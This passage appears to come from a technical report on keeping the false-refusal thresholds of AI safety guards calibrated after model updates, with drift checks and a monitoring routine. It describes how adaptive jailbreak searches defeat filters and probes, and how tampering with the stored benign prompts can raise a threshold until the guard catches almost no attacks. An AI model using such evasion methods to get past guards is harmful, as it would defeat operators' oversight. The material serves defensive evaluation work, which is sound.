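A more controlled experiment suggests that the content of the training matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned versions of one Mistral model on general instructions and on two safety datasets, for equal numbers of steps. After the safety training, the frozen thresholds missed their target false-refusal rate by more than five times as much as after the general training, measured on a logarithmic scale. Each version came from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result gives developers reason to recheck their probes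 after retraining a model to be safer.

### Estimating the new rate without labels

In most cells, two numbers account for the change in FPR: the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for their values before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ for their values after it. Shire and Kim's two-moment model turns each old score x into

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new values reach the threshold. They tested it on the nine second-phase updates at seven layers each. In 57 of the 63 cases, the model gave the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5. Many of those cases were easy because the rate had barely moved. Among the 22 where it had moved, the model was right in 17, and a version that used only the change in the mean was right in 9. The model needs the scores from after the update, so it explains a change but does not forecast one.

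The researchers also built a check that an operator can run before releasing an update. It assumes that benign scores follow a bell curve and estimates the ratio of the new FPR to the old one as

[1 − Φ((τ − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most one half. The ratio is 3.4 for the strong guard with 0.5 added to every score. The operator needs only the updated model and the benign prompts originally used to set the threshold, so they don't have to label anything new.

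Shire and Kim tried several checks on 156 combinations of first-phase update, dataset and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cells that it flagged | Other cells that it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve estimate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
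| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

Counting the stored prompts that now reach the threshold works about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. The formula might help an operator with a 0.1% budget and only 1,000 stored prompts, since the count would then depend on a single prompt. But the formula would depend on the bell curve being accurate far out in the tail, where real scores are least likely to follow it.

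### Resetting the threshold

If the rate has moved, the operator can reapply the quantile rule to the updated model's scores on the stored benign prompts, without changing the probe. In the nine first-phase cells, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold to match the original false-refusal budget does not restore the old detection rate. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught 79% of attacks at the old threshold and 35% at the new one. It had caught 40% before the update, so the update made this probe slightly worse at a matched false-refusal budget.

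To reset the threshold for a new model, the operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because the old scores no longer apply. The prompts must also represent current traffic, or the reset will restore the false-refusal rate only for past traffic. Finally, they must be protected from tampering, because someone who adds a few harmful prompts to the stored set can push the new threshold so high that the guard catches almost no attacks.

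An operator without stored prompts might instead reset the threshold on live traffic so that the guard flags the same share of all requests as before. Shire and Kim found that this works while the share of harmful requests stays constant. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the guard became more lenient, with the FPR falling to less than a third of its target and the detection rate falling to between 21% and 32%.

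Malware detection has dealt with this problem for longer. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) describes the usual practice, in which a vendor adjusts each model's threshold to a target false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and sends customers a new model about once a quarter.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, recalibrates a security classifier's scores at every release. Attackers change their methods quickly, so developers retrain often, and each retraining changes what a raw score means. Berlin's method refits a conversion on benign scores so that converted scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 always correspond to FPRs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% respectively. A customer who blocks at 0.5 can keep that setting through every update. In a test on credit card transactions, with about 60,000 benign ones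 for fitting, the realised FPR was 0.1005% for a target of 0.1%. The conversion was therefore accurate for one model on one dataset, but Berlin did not test it across a series of releases.

Customers of a hosted guard may not know when it has changed. OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

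### When harmless traffic changes

The FPR can change even if the model and the guard stay the same, because the mix of requests can change. The earlier guard flags 0.5% of general prompts and 10% of biology prompts. If biology grew from 2% to 10% of a chatbot's requests, perhaps because a university signed up, the guard's FPR would rise from about 0.7% to 1.45%.

Scores can vary widely between ordinary tasks. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger activates in a model. A small model proposes words, and the detector's score is the share that the main model accepts. A low share is suspicious. Clean prompts averaged 0.83 on mathematics problems and 0.68 on news summaries, so a threshold that suits mathematics could flag many summaries. Prompts with the trigger scored far below all four kinds of clean prompt in the test, so the paper recommends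 keeping the detector and recalibrating it on representative traffic.

Sometimes a new threshold can restore the FPR only by making the detector useless. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested MalConv, a neural network that looks for malware in a program's raw bytes. It caught 99.9% of malware at an FPR of 0.1% when the harmless programs came from familiar software-building tools. When they came from tools missing from its training data, MalConv gave 18% of them a score above 0.999. Its AUROC was still 0.958, but no threshold with an FPR of 1% or less caught any malware. A different classifier, which used structural features of the files, still caught 99.2%.

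Raff and colleagues describe a smaller case of the same kind, in which a detector for malicious Office documents kept flagging 58 harmless files through several versions of the model. Most of the files came from two financial tools that many businesses relied on. Some scored close to 100%, so a threshold high enough to pass them all would have passed nearly everything else.

Prompt guards can fail in this way too. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. When the test switched to attacks hidden in documents, one detector flagged 40% of harmless documents at its deployed threshold.

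### When attackers adapt

Matching two guards at a false-positive rate of 1% equalizes only the share of harmless prompts they flag. Their detection rates still depend on which attacks the evaluator chose. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a text filter and an activation probe to each flag 1% of the same 805 general instructions, then tried three kinds of attack prompt on Vicuna.

| Attack prompts | Filter blocks | Probe blocks |
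|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in plain words | 0% | 89% |
| The same requests with one fixed suffix | 100% | 22% |
| Prompts that an automated search tailored to each guard | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator would choose the probe after testing only plain requests but the filter after testing only the suffix. Neither helped against an attacker who adapted to the guard.

Even a large lead under adaptive attack may hold for only one attack method. In the same study, the tailored search had an attack success rate (ASR) of 74% with no defense, 65% against a defense that votes over altered copies of the prompt, and 3% against a separate guard model. Another automated method had an ASR of 22% with no defense and 19% against either defense. It tried about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search, so the number of attempts can't explain why it did better against the guard model.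 The two defenses had different false-refusal rates in this test, but matching them would not have shown that the guard model's lead depended on the attack.

Results on a fixed set of attacks are useful because many attackers probably reuse published prompts. But a ranking based on those results applies only to known attacks, and it may change once people start attacking each guard specifically. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence supports no universal ranking of jailbreak defenses, because researchers tested them with different attack budgets and assumptions about the attacker's access. It recommends testing each defense with attacks that the developers held out and also with new attacks. Bounty programs like Anthropic's generate new attacks, but at much greater expense.

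New attacks can also change the false-refusal rate indirectly, because a developer who discovers one may retrain the guard or lower its threshold, and either change can make the guard refuse more harmless requests.

### A monitoring routine

The sample sizes below come from a planning rule in Berlin. To measure a rate p to within a relative margin r, an operator needs about 4/(r²p) benign prompts. The release check uses a margin of 50% and the monthly check uses 25%.

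| When | What to measure | Sample for a 1% budget | Sample for a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change to the model, guard, system prompt or input processing | FPR on stored benign prompts at the current threshold | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Every day | Share of live requests that the guard flags | All requests | All requests |
| Every month | FPR on a fresh sample of traffic | 6,400 | 64,000 |
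| At each release, and when a new attack appears | Detection rate for each attack family | About 400 attacks per family | About 400 attacks per family |

The monthly interval is a judgment call, and a service whose customers change quickly should check more often. The release check should also include hard and specialist benign sets, because the Phi update affected XSTest much more than the main benign set.

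With 1,600 prompts and a true FPR of 1%, the operator expects 16 flags. An alarm set at 24 or more flags has about a 4% chance of going off when the FPR hasn't changed and about a 94% chance when it has doubled. Monthly checks have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm over a year, which is tolerable if an alarm only leads to a larger sample.

In the monthly check, reviewers have to read only the flagged requests to remove real attacks from the count. At an FPR of 0.1%, a sample of 64,000 requests produces about 64 flags.

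The daily flag rate takes no extra work to measure, and it is close to the FPR when attacks are rare. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, they add at most 0.01 percentage points to the flag rate. A service with a million requests a day and an FPR of 1% would see about 10,000 flags a day, give or take 200, so a rise to 1.1% would be noticeable within a day. Reading a hundred random flags then helps show whether the extra ones are attacks or harmless requests.

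Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that the flag rate does not reveal attacks the guard misses. They trained probes on the internal state of Llama Guard 3 to estimate when its verdicts were wrong, and set an alarm for a sustained rise in likely errors. In simulations, they gradually added prompts from a harm category that the probes had not seen in training. The alarm went off for all ten categories, typically when the new prompts had reached 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 400 of them would have arrived on the simulated schedule. A monitor like this can detect a large increase in unfamiliar requests but would probably miss 100 attacks in a million, so the operator still has to search for those through red teaming and account reviews.

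When the monthly FPR is too high, the operator can rescore the stored prompts to help find the cause. If their rate has risen too, the model or the guard has changed, and the operator can reset the threshold. If the stored prompts still give 1% while new traffic gives 2%, the users have changed, and the operator should replace the stored set before resetting the threshold. In either case, the operator needs to rerun the attacks at the new threshold for every guard in the comparison, because each may have drifted by a different amount.
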